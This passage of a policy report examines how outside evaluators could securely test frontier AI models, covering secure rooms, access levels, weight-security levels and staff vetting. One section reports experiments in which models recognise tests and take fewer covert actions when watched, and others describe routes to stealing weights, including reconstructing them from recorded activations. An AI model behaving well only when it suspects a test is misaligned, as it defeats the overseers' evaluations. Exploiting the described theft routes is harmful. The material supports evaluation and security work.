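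The rules are also about to change. In January 2025 the director of national intelligence required all SCIFs to meet the current standard by the end of 2028. In May 2026 officials withdrew the requirement for compliance plans and said a revised standard was coming. Stolley (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, expects that many existing rooms will need a complete rebuild to add stronger shielding. An evaluator that built a SCIF now could face a second large bill within a few years. Critics writing for AFCEA, a defence technology association, blame much of the cost on officials who try to remove every vulnerability without weighing the risk at each site.

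### Sharing or renting a secure room

A small evaluator could avoid most of the cost of building a SCIF by working in another organisation's under a co-use agreement and accepting its accreditation conditions. ODNI's *Report on Common Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility* (2020) says co-use has happened thousands of times and works well. However, every SCIF needs a sponsoring US agency, and ODNI ties a contractor's accreditation to a specific contract. An evaluator therefore could not get its own SCIF accredited just in case a developer needed it.

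Congress had asked ODNI to consider neutral rooms that many organisations could use. ODNI objected that each agency has its own security requirements and computer systems, and that agencies could not afford rooms used only occasionally. It also argued that accrediting a company's room without a government need would give that company an unfair advantage. These objections are weaker for a room that an agency sets up specifically for AI evaluations, because the agency could certify the need and many evaluators could use the same equipment.

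Commercial landlords now rent out accredited rooms, but according to Area Development, providers are few, prices are high and some agencies forbid renting. A rented room would also lack computers capable of running a frontier model.

### Authorising the computers

A computer needs its own approval even inside an accredited room. Isotec Security, a security vendor, notes that intelligence systems come under a separate directive, ICD 503. In general, security staff write a plan covering every machine, program, connection and type of user. They choose safeguards to match the sensitivity of the data, and assessors test those safeguards. An authorising official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The approval applies to the system described in the plan, so a significant change can require another review.

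Evaluators' software is difficult to fit into this process. It often relies on many open-source packages that change constantly. Some tools download code during a test or send answers to another company's model for grading, neither of which works on an isolated network. Tools for testing cyber abilities may include attack programs that security scanners would flag. If the team found a bug halfway through a four-week test, the corrected program might have to go through the same checks as the original. Someone would also have to review the results for classified information before the team could take them away.

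The isolation does have one important benefit: on such a network, the agents in AISI's cyber test could not have reached real people.

Officials could shorten the delays by approving a sealed test area in advance. Evaluators could run any code inside it, and security staff would check only what entered and left. This would be safest if the area held only the model and the test materials, because unreviewed code might read anything else stored there.

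### Where to put the servers

An ordinary secure room lacks the power and cooling that a frontier model needs. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights take up two terabytes. If a server has eight AI chips with a combined 1.4 terabytes of memory and draws 14 kilowatts, the model would need two servers just to answer questions, and they would give off as much heat as about 19 portable heaters.

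Full retraining needs much more memory, because the servers must store several extra numbers for each weight. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 32 terabytes for this model. That would take at least 23 servers drawing over 300 kilowatts, although methods that train only a small set of added weights would need far fewer. The room's shielding makes extra power and cooling harder to install, because every cable, pipe and duct through it is a possible leak.

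The rules allow an entire data centre to be built as a SCIF. The SL5 Standard includes secure enclaves for AI, and some proposals would have the government own such sites. But existing security standards offer only partial guidance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. Chips in a training cluster exchange so much data that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to inspect it. Outside classified settings, the standards also rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals.

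**Linking a room to distant weights.** Evaluators could instead work at terminals in a secure room while the model runs in the developer's data centre. The room then only has to protect what people see, say and write down, and the developer can limit how much data leaves the data centre. This limit protects the weights only if the connection is slow. At one megabit per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days to transfer, so a thief who used the whole connection throughout a four-week test could take about 15% of them. At one gigabit per second, the thief could take all of them in under five hours.

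A slow connection is enough for reading a model's answers but not for transferring large records of its internal signals. The evaluators would therefore need to run their analysis programs next to the weights and receive only the results.

The accreditation rules still apply to this arrangement if the test is classified, because the servers in the data centre compute every answer and so process any classified information it contains. For compartmented intelligence, the data centre would also have to be an accredited SCIF. If the model and the test are unclassified, neither end needs accreditation, and the developer can use whichever SCIF precautions seem worthwhile, such as banning phones and recording who enters.

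### Three places to run a white-box test

The table compares the main locations, assuming that the weights are stored where the test takes place.

| | Developer's premises | Government site | Evaluator's own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | None outside the developer | One more | One more for each evaluator |
| Computing power | Ample | Depends on the agency | Usually too little |
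| Freedom to use one's own tools | Depends on the developer | Low on a classified network | High |
| Independence | Weak from the developer | Strong from the developer, weaker from the government | Strong |
| Cost to the evaluator | Low | Low to moderate | Very high |

The weights are safest on the developer's premises, provided the developer controls the copies that the test creates. Retraining produces checkpoints, saved versions of the model that let a run restart after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation describes each one as a portable copy of the model. A team that retrains a model to remove its refusals could leave dozens of checkpoints on the developer's storage, some with no safeguards. The developer should protect these checkpoints as carefully as the original model and delete them when the test ends.

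The main weakness of testing on the developer's own machines is that the evaluators are less independent. The developer can see which questions they ask and could later train the model to do well on them. It might also delay a tool that was producing embarrassing results. A contract can restrict what the developer does with this information, and a separate security team could review the logs solely for signs of theft. But the evaluators would find it hard to prove that the developer had kept to these terms.

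A government site is the natural place for a classified test, and the developer has less power over the work there. But the extra copy of the weights creates another target, and the agency may want to buy or use the model it is testing. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked tamper-resistant hardware for weights eighth in importance. This hardware would make such copies less risky, but engineers still have to design and build it.

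Keeping the weights at the evaluator's own site gives the evaluator the most freedom, but it is hard to justify for frontier models. Four organisations would need four copies, each with a small staff to protect it from foreign intelligence services. Few evaluators could afford the servers, let alone a secure data centre. An evaluator's office is much better suited to terminals linked to weights that stay with the developer.

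The example team should use such a link, because the model's weights are unclassified. The four evaluators could work in a locked room at a university or in their own office, with their phones outside, and run their tools in a sealed area of the developer's data centre. They would need no government sponsor, and the two foreign members could take part if export rules allow it. A SCIF whose planning began on 4 January 2027, the first day of the test, would probably not open before 2028.

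The team should leave out detailed questions about nuclear weapons design, because a correct answer could be Restricted Data. Specialists with Q clearances should ask those questions at an Energy Department laboratory, on a system authorised for the material. The developer would have to supply the laboratory with one copy of the weights.

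## Need-to-know and the depth of evaluators' access

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but doesn't entitle them to see any particular secret, even if they work for a cleared employer in an accredited room. Under Executive Order 13526, a person may access classified information only if officials have found them eligible, they have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know.

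A need-to-know is a decision, separate from granting a clearance, that someone requires specific information for an authorised task. For contractors, eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* gives that decision to an "authorized holder", someone who already has lawful access to the information. The task must be essential to a classified contract or programme. An engineer who asks a colleague for a file therefore depends on the colleague's judgement, however high the engineer's clearance.

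Need-to-know limits how much any one careless or disloyal person can give away. It could do the same in model testing, where different tests require very different kinds of access. But in government, need-to-know relies on someone being able to say what a task requires and on the holder of the information being fair-minded, and neither is certain when outsiders test a company's model.

### Compartments, two-person control and least privilege

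Agencies apply need-to-know more formally to their most sensitive material. Each compartment of intelligence has its own list of approved people, so someone with a Top Secret clearance and access to one compartment cannot read another. A special access programme adds safeguards beyond the normal ones for its classification level. Only a few senior officials can create one, usually after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal eligibility rules are not enough. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review the programme every year.

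Two-person control restricts what anyone can do alone. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. A guard who watches a researcher type would satisfy this definition only if the guard understood the code.

The principle of "least privilege" comes from computer security. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines it as giving each user, or each program acting for a user, only the access necessary for its assigned task. It resembles need-to-know, but it restricts what an account can do rather than what a person can learn. The difference is useful for model weights because a program can compute with them without the person who wrote it ever seeing them.

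| Rule | What it restricts | Who or what applies it | Possible use in model testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know | The information a person may learn | A holder of the information | Choosing who may read dangerous answers |
| Compartment or special access programme | A sensitive subject, to a list of approved people | An agency | Listing who may work on the model's internals |
| Two-person control | What anyone can do alone | Two qualified people | Approving any copy of the weights |
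| Least privilege | What an account or program can do | The computer system | Letting a program read internal signals but not export weights |

A developer that applied least privilege strictly might shut evaluators out. *AC-6 Least Privilege*, an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, has an option that bars outsiders from privileged access to a system. However, it counts contractors and guest researchers as insiders if the organisation gives them a status equivalent to an employee's. The organisation considers need-to-know and citizenship, among other factors, when granting that status. An evaluator could qualify as a guest researcher without a government clearance.

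### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators need a common way to describe what a test requires. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; written reasoning; earlier versions from training; versions without refusals; filters switched on or off | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; probabilities of possible next tokens; filters' responses | Full access to internal signals and to the filters; retraining towards a goal that the evaluator defines |
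| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions); outline of internal test results; list of safeguards and how well they perform | Detailed testing methods; settings for tools and data sources | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; thresholds at which filters act; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

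Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They derived the levels partly from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who sign the code commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term.

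Evaluators have often received less than even the lowest level of access. Apollo Research and AISI had no more than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, outsiders had not tried white-box methods on any closed model, so the case for AL3 relied on results from models with public weights. They thought developers could easily provide AL2, because interfaces, secure hardware and secrecy agreements can probably control its risks.

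More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Extra documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. Sometimes, though, one kind of access can replace another. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind each answer needs fewer repeated queries to get a reliable result, so a developer in a hurry could provide those probabilities instead of extra days of testing.

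AL3 in this scheme does not include a copy of the weights, but the RUSI paper by Hurel and colleagues, which adopts the three levels, defines AL3 as including full access to them. A contract for "AL3 access" should therefore state whether the evaluator may read or copy the weights.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues developed their framework through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and through individual consultations. The 39 experts involved came from AI developers, evaluators, government and elsewhere. Google supported the project, so readers have reason to check whether the framework favours developers, although the paper argues against blanket restrictions on access.

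The framework covers seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden trigger.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
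- **Accidental exposure:** someone releases sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account still works after the test has ended.

The paper treats real-world harm, or "weaponisation", as a possible outcome of the other risks. Its summary counts six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows. A high rating means the access is a primary means of attack, a medium rating means it helps substantially, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives the ratings for five of the risks, with a dash where the matrix has none.

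| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
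| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, but that reading them carries a higher risk of theft. This makes sense because someone can have a model retrained without seeing its weights. A developer worried mainly about foreign intelligence services should therefore be more careful about what evaluators can read and export than about whether they can retrain the model.

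The category "reading internals" is too broad to determine how to treat a particular evaluator, because it covers both someone who can download the weights and someone who sees a few internal signals through a restricted interface. The high rating for theft fits the first much better. Some of the attacks behind the ratings are still hypothetical.

The paper lists technical, procedural and contractual controls separately. It recommends guarding against theft with secure hardware, systems that block exports, session logs, staff screening and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Accounts should expire automatically, because a forgotten login is dangerous at every level of access. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares responsibility for most of the others.

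### Models that recognise tests

The strongest argument for giving outside evaluators deeper access is that some models can detect when they are being tested. Such a model might behave well during the test and worse in real use. An evaluator who only reads its answers could wrongly conclude that it behaves well in both.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published jointly with the auditing institute AVERI, reports an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in another comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned a test, so ordinary testing would have understated how often it did so.

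This experiment required more than standard black-box access because the researchers had to change the model's reasoning partway through. They did not need the weights or the model's internal signals, so the experiment is more direct evidence for letting evaluators edit a model's reasoning than for giving them full white-box access.

In Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test 0.8% of the time. By analysing internal signals, Anthropic found that the model recognised a test without saying so 6.5% of the time. With another tool, which translates internal signals into sentences, it found signs of this 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the signals associated with recognising tests in two models, some kinds of bad behaviour increased.

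If a model recognises a test without saying so, evaluators cannot detect this from its answers or reasoning, so they need access to some internal signals. Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive these by default whenever they can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. The minimum access it proposes also includes raw written reasoning, retraining, all relevant tools and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's recognition of tests, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent control.

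Apollo Research stands to benefit from deeper access, and the main findings about internal signals came from Anthropic's own staff, who had ample opportunity to study their model. Still, the fact that the developer's staff produced these findings is a good reason to let outsiders repeat the work, since a developer's claim that its model behaves well may depend on these measurements. None of the experiments shows that evaluators need their own copy of the weights.

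### Matching four tests to the least access

Suppose each member of the example team runs one test on the developer's unreleased model. One asks it about biological weapons, another retrains it to draw out hidden abilities, a third studies its internal signals, and the fourth tries to defeat its safeguards. The table gives the least access that each test would probably need, with the theft ratings from Hurel and colleagues.

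| Test | Least access that suffices | Level | Theft rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about weapons | Queries to a version without refusals or filters; written reasoning | AL1 | Medium |
| Retraining for hidden ability | Sending training data to the developer's machines, then querying the result | AL2 | Medium |
| Study of internal signals | Running analysis programs on signals from selected layers of the network | Part of AL3 | High, but lower if nobody can read or export weights |
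| Check of safeguards | Queries to the finished product; the filters' responses | AL2 | Medium |

An evaluator who tests what a model knows about weapons needs a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal would hide that knowledge. The theft risk is that someone could train an imitation on its answers. A test of 2,000 questions, each asked ten times, yields 20,000 answers. That is far too few to copy everything a frontier model can do, but it might be enough to improve a smaller model's knowledge of weapons. The developer should therefore cap the number of queries, and the evaluation team should restrict who can read the answers.

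**Retraining for hidden ability.** The evaluator writes the training examples and sends them through an interface. The developer's machines use them to retrain a separate copy of the model, which the evaluator queries. The evaluator doesn't need to see the weights or define a new training goal, so AL2 is enough. The bigger danger is the retrained copy, which may answer any request. Two people, one from each side, could confirm its deletion when the test ends.

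To find out whether the model recognises tests, the evaluator can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on internal signals from a few layers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists several other methods that work with access to individual layers, including adding a signal to steer the model's behaviour. The paper classes this kind of work as grey-box, so the evaluator may not need all the access that AL3 grants.

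The probe should run beside the model because its results are much smaller than the signals it reads. Suppose each layer represents a token as 16,384 numbers of two bytes each. The signals from one layer for a million tokens would then take up about 33 gigabytes, and sending them to the evaluator at one megabit per second would take about three days. If the probe instead returns a four-byte score for each token, the results take up four megabytes and arrive in about half a minute.

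Raw signals can also reveal weights. Much of a network's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a new list *y*:

*y* = *Wx*

An evaluator who records both *x* and *y* for enough different inputs can solve for *W*. With lists of 16,384 numbers, about 16,384 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough in principle, but rounding errors would require more in practice. The developer can make this much harder by not exposing both *x* and *y* for the same table. Limiting exports also helps, because a thief who reconstructs the whole model still has to get out about as much data as the weights contain.

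To check a model's safeguards, the evaluator attacks the product as customers would use it and sees how the filters respond to each attempt. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, with details of their design, scores and known weaknesses. The main secret is a successful method of attack, not the weights, so the traditional form of need-to-know, which limits who learns a fact, matters most.

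Only the person who studies internal signals would have access rated high for theft risk, and the developer can reduce that risk without removing the person. The team should have four separate accounts, so that a stolen login gives an attacker only one kind of access.

However, too much separation would harm the work. The retraining test might reveal an ability that the weapons questions had missed, and the internal signals might show why. If each evaluator could see only their own results, nobody would connect these findings. Team members should share their conclusions freely and restrict only the dangerous details, such as working recipes and methods of attack.

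### When evaluators cannot say what they need

Need-to-know works best when someone can describe a task in advance, but evaluators are often looking for something nobody has thought of. A researcher who asked for the signals from layer 40 to look for something hidden in the model often could not say what it might be or why it would appear in that layer.

Intelligence agencies have had the same difficulty. The 9/11 Commission criticised need-to-know for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000, but it had not distributed it and nobody asked for it. The Congressional Research Service (2011) also warns that if agencies restrict information too narrowly, it may not reach the people who need it.

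One possible reply is to widen access in stages. The evaluators would start at AL1, and their contract would list findings that automatically give them more access, such as written reasoning that mentions a test, a sharp rise in ability after light retraining, or very different results from two versions of the same model. The developer and evaluators should agree on this list before the test. If the evaluators instead had to make two requests and wait five business days for each answer, they would lose half of a 20-day test.

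Staged access has a serious weakness. A model that recognises tests without showing it most needs a closer look, but it may produce none of the findings that unlock deeper access. One evaluator should therefore be able to run probes on selected layers from the first day, while the others could begin with less access.

Another reply is to approve a line of research without requiring a reason for each item. Executive Order 13526 provides a precedent by letting agencies waive need-to-know for people doing historical research. A senior official must state in writing that the access is consistent with national security, and the agency must take steps to protect the information. The comparison is loose because historians mostly ask for old documents, but the waiver shows that a strict secrecy system can accommodate researchers who don't yet know what they will find.

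A developer could similarly approve "any analysis of whether the model recognises tests" and let the evaluators choose the layers and methods. It would control the risk through the sealed test area, the export limit and the logs. This would give evaluators much more freedom than a list of approved queries, but the developer would depend more on those controls.

### When the developer decides

In government, the holder of a secret normally decides who needs it. If AI developers copied this rule, the company being evaluated would decide what its evaluators could see. The framework by Hurel and colleagues has this problem because it makes most procedural controls a joint responsibility but assigns need-to-know approval to the developer alone. A developer could refuse access for a sound security reason, or because it feared what the evaluators would find, and outsiders would struggle to tell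 which.

Government agencies can also use secrecy to hide their mistakes, and the classification order partly guards against this. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the classification system, must have access to special access programmes to oversee them. An agency can limit access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone in extremely sensitive cases, but it can't exclude the office altogether. Developers could accept a similar rule that lets them limit how many evaluators study a model's internals, but not to zero.

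Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff used in their tests, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The proposal also answers many security objections, because the developer has already built the tools and considered the access worthwhile.

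Parity does not help if the developer's own tests are shallow. A company that never studies its model's internal signals would not have to give outsiders access to them, and might have a reason to avoid such studies. Evaluators would also need a reliable account of what the internal testers did. Parity would work better alongside a minimum level of access. Apollo Research suggests that governments could set this minimum through guidance on the EU Code of Practice or their own rules for buying AI systems.

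An independent decision-maker could settle individual disputes. The evaluator would submit a short request naming the test, the access it needs and for how many days. The developer could propose a safer way to provide the access, such as running the evaluator's program on its own machines. If the two sides still disagreed, a technically qualified person whom neither could dismiss would decide within, say, two business days. A government institute could supply that person, provided its government did not plan to buy the model.

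The developer would probably still need the power to stop an immediate threat, such as a program that had begun copying weights. It should have to explain the interruption to the decision-maker promptly, and the evaluator should get the lost days back. Otherwise, a developer could use a false alarm to shorten the evaluation.

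## Security levels for model weights and what they ask of people

How closely a developer should control its evaluators depends on whom it is trying to keep out. A developer worried only about amateur hackers can give an evaluator an account and a strong password, but one that expects attacks from the best foreign intelligence services has to consider that an evaluator might work for one of them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels according to the attackers each is meant to stop, and most later proposals for protecting weights use these levels.

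### Attackers and their routes to the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at frontier AI companies. They described five grades of attacker, from hobbyists to the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. They also listed 38 routes to the weights, including stolen passwords, break-ins and tampering with a supplier's software. With the experts' help, the researchers rated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed by each route, on a scale of 1 to 5. A security measure belongs to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks.

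The scores are rough averages. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about human spying and what the strongest states can do, the areas where vetting matters most.

Five of the 38 routes involve recruiting or pressuring people. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, threaten one, or train a candidate to apply for a job. It can also pay the organisation's leaders for access, or gain influence over the whole organisation, for example through a grant that looks harmless. An evaluation nonprofit that depends on a few donors could be vulnerable to such a grant.

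RAND also points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for by inventing an identity and a purpose that suit the target's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, or that companies should be more open, might hand over secrets believing it would serve that cause. Some evaluators entered the field because of such concerns. A background investigation would probably miss this risk, because the evaluator would not know of any foreign contact to declare and would have no wish to help a foreign state.

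### What each level requires of insiders

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who may reach the weights | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | Basic security training; a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Regular training; fake phishing emails to test staff; logs of all sensitive activity |
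| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | At most 100 people through an interface that limits output, 50 directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies | Background checks for all employees; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state services | As at SL3, but no third parties | An insider-threat programme that matches government policy; a stricter one for people with direct access; occasional integrity tests |
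| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | As at SL4, but nobody may work alone | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material |

Protection against insiders begins at SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at SL2. At SL4, its model for people with direct access is the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to monitor people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, any system that holds the weights needs protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence, but RAND does not specify that every user must hold a Top Secret clearance.

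The limits on how many people can have access to the weights were among the most disputed parts of the study. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Cutting access from 400 equally trustworthy employees to 100 would remove three-quarters of the insider risk. But a cap makes evaluators compete with engineers for places. A developer that adopts one should reserve some places for evaluators in advance, or the cap will give it an easy reason to refuse them.

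RAND accepts larger numbers when the interface makes copying difficult. At SL3, it gives three acceptable ways to work with the weights:

- **Approved functions.** People use only operations that security staff have certified as hard to misuse, such as sending in text and receiving an answer.
- **Limited output.** People run any program they like beside the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave, such as 400 kilobytes an hour.
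- **An isolated room.** People work freely on a computer with no outside connections, and no electronic storage may enter or leave.

The limited-output method would suit the member of the example team who studies internal signals. At 400 kilobytes an hour, exporting the four megabytes of scores from a probe would take ten hours, but exporting the 33 gigabytes of raw signals behind them would take more than nine years. However, RAND warns that many existing tools for studying a model's internals fail all three tests because they give users full access to the weights. Evaluators would have to adapt their software before arriving.

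### Where developers stand

No public assessment from 2026 appears to assign a security level to a named developer. The available evidence consists of companies' plans and experts' general estimates.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) compared two companies' published commitments with RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have done more than they promised, and their plans may have changed since.

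Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They thought SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. These estimates suggest that the typical developer is still below SL3 and so lacks adequate defences against disloyal insiders.

### The SL5 Standard

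*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer would have to build to reach the highest level. It is a draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that consults security staff from frontier developers, data-centre companies and government. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This goal is earlier than the forecast by Gekker and colleagues, who expect SL5 to take five years or more. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes.

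The standard's threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the help of a state's infrastructure. The task force mainly has in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a developer might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept keeping the model off the internet. The standard therefore protects research methods, data going into the model and the model's outputs, as well as the weights. It also treats a misaligned model as a possible insider, although this version contains no measures specific to that threat.

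For buildings, the standard adopts parts of ICD 705, the directive that governs SCIFs. Every computer with a network path to protected information must sit inside a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to those rules. Unlike in the government system, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the area, and the developer's own vetting replaces government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because the accrediting officer works for the company that wants to start using the area.

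Within the isolated network, the most sensitive models run in separate areas called Weight Enclaves. Any work that needs direct access to the weights must take place there, including training, retraining and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how signals inside a network produce its behaviour). Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so stealing the weights would take too long to be useful, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

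An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. This seriously hinders interpretability research, in which people usually try a program, look at the result and change the program. If testing and signing took two working days, an evaluator with 20 days could try about ten versions. Thiergart and colleagues say it is uncertain whether some of their controls on code can work for interpretability. A sealed area for unsigned code, with only a narrow channel out for results, would suit evaluators better, but the standard allows such experimental code only outside the enclaves.

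Two other rules would affect outside tests, probably without anyone having intended it:

- The developer must screen all data from outside for attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the standard includes evaluation data in this. An evaluator who checks safeguards brings exactly that kind of material. Human reviewers could release it from quarantine, but they would then see the test before the model did.
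- To save bandwidth, the standard suggests removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Evaluators often need that reasoning to tell whether a model has recognised a test.

A developer could solve both problems by letting evaluators' programs read the reasoning inside the enclave and by agreeing on a separate route for hostile prompts.

### Five sensitivity levels for people

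The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels according to the access it involves, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. People at each level must meet the obligations listed for that level in the table, as well as those for all lower levels.

| Level | Vetting | What the person must accept |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed disclosure form | A standard secrecy agreement and monitoring |
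| SenL-3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on other employment |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the person and referees | Giving notice of travel; joint approval of sensitive operations |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

The form is a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire for US clearance applicants. The developer checks the answers against sources that a private company can lawfully use. Monitoring also increases with the level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lower levels to close watch by the developer over how people use the most restricted systems at SenL-5.

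The developer rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when they move to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern. RAND's benchmark is stricter, with screening every six months from SL3 upwards. An embedded evaluator who stayed for a year would be rescreened at least once under RAND's benchmark and probably not at all under the standard.

The standard also has a two-person rule. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. A SenL-5 holder must escort anyone without that clearance throughout their visit, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. These rules would stop a recruited insider from acting alone even if vetting had failed.

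### Government clearance or private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of government clearances that a private company can feasibly achieve. They doubt it is strong enough against the attackers they describe, and list this first among their open questions. They suggest that a government could help through classified contracts that let staff get clearances, arrangements for sharing information, and new legal powers.

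| | Private vetting | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | An official |
| Sources | Those lawfully open to private companies | These, plus government and intelligence records |
| A false answer | Loss of the job or access | Possible criminal prosecution |
| Legal requirement | Compliance with employment and privacy law | A sponsor and a need for classified information |

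Private vetting lets a developer start at once, decide how long the process takes, and cover unclassified weights. But privacy law may restrict how closely the developer can monitor people. Thiergart and colleagues name California, where many AI companies are based, and Illinois as states where it is uncertain how much monitoring the law allows.

The government's main advantage over private investigators is its records. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant has met a foreign handler, which a private investigator is unlikely to discover by interviewing friends and former employers. These records help mainly with candidates whom a foreign service recruited before they applied.

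The task force's doubt is therefore well founded for a few weight custodians at SL5, because a hostile state would have strong reason to plant or recruit them. It is a weaker argument for requiring government clearances for people who work through an interface that prevents copying.

### Proposals for a larger government role

Nevo argues that companies will not pay for enough security on their own. A stolen or sabotaged model may mostly harm other people, and a developer that spends heavily on protection can fall behind rivals that do not. Nevo proposes a two- to three-year government programme to make SL5 available, without requiring every developer to use it.

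Nevo wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design personnel screening with DCSA. The process would have to balance security against hiring speed, and might need exceptions to employment law. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, as a precedent. The comparison is useful because companies own most of those plants too, and many of the workers never need to see classified information.

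Nevo's other main proposal is for SL5 data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would begin with small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones. Only vetted people needed to operate a site could enter it. Government ownership would make it easier to apply official vetting but also give the government much more control over who could test the models inside.

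The essay also recommends faster clearances for important staff at AI companies, so that agencies can share classified threat warnings with them. This use of clearances is easier to justify than requiring them for access to weights, because the warnings are classified. A developer's head of security could hold a clearance to receive the warnings while the evaluators worked without one.

Gekker and colleagues propose government-supported background checks and monitoring for staff at private AI companies. The government would either extend clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or use selected parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. They warn that excessive restrictions could slow research and make companies less attractive to talented people.

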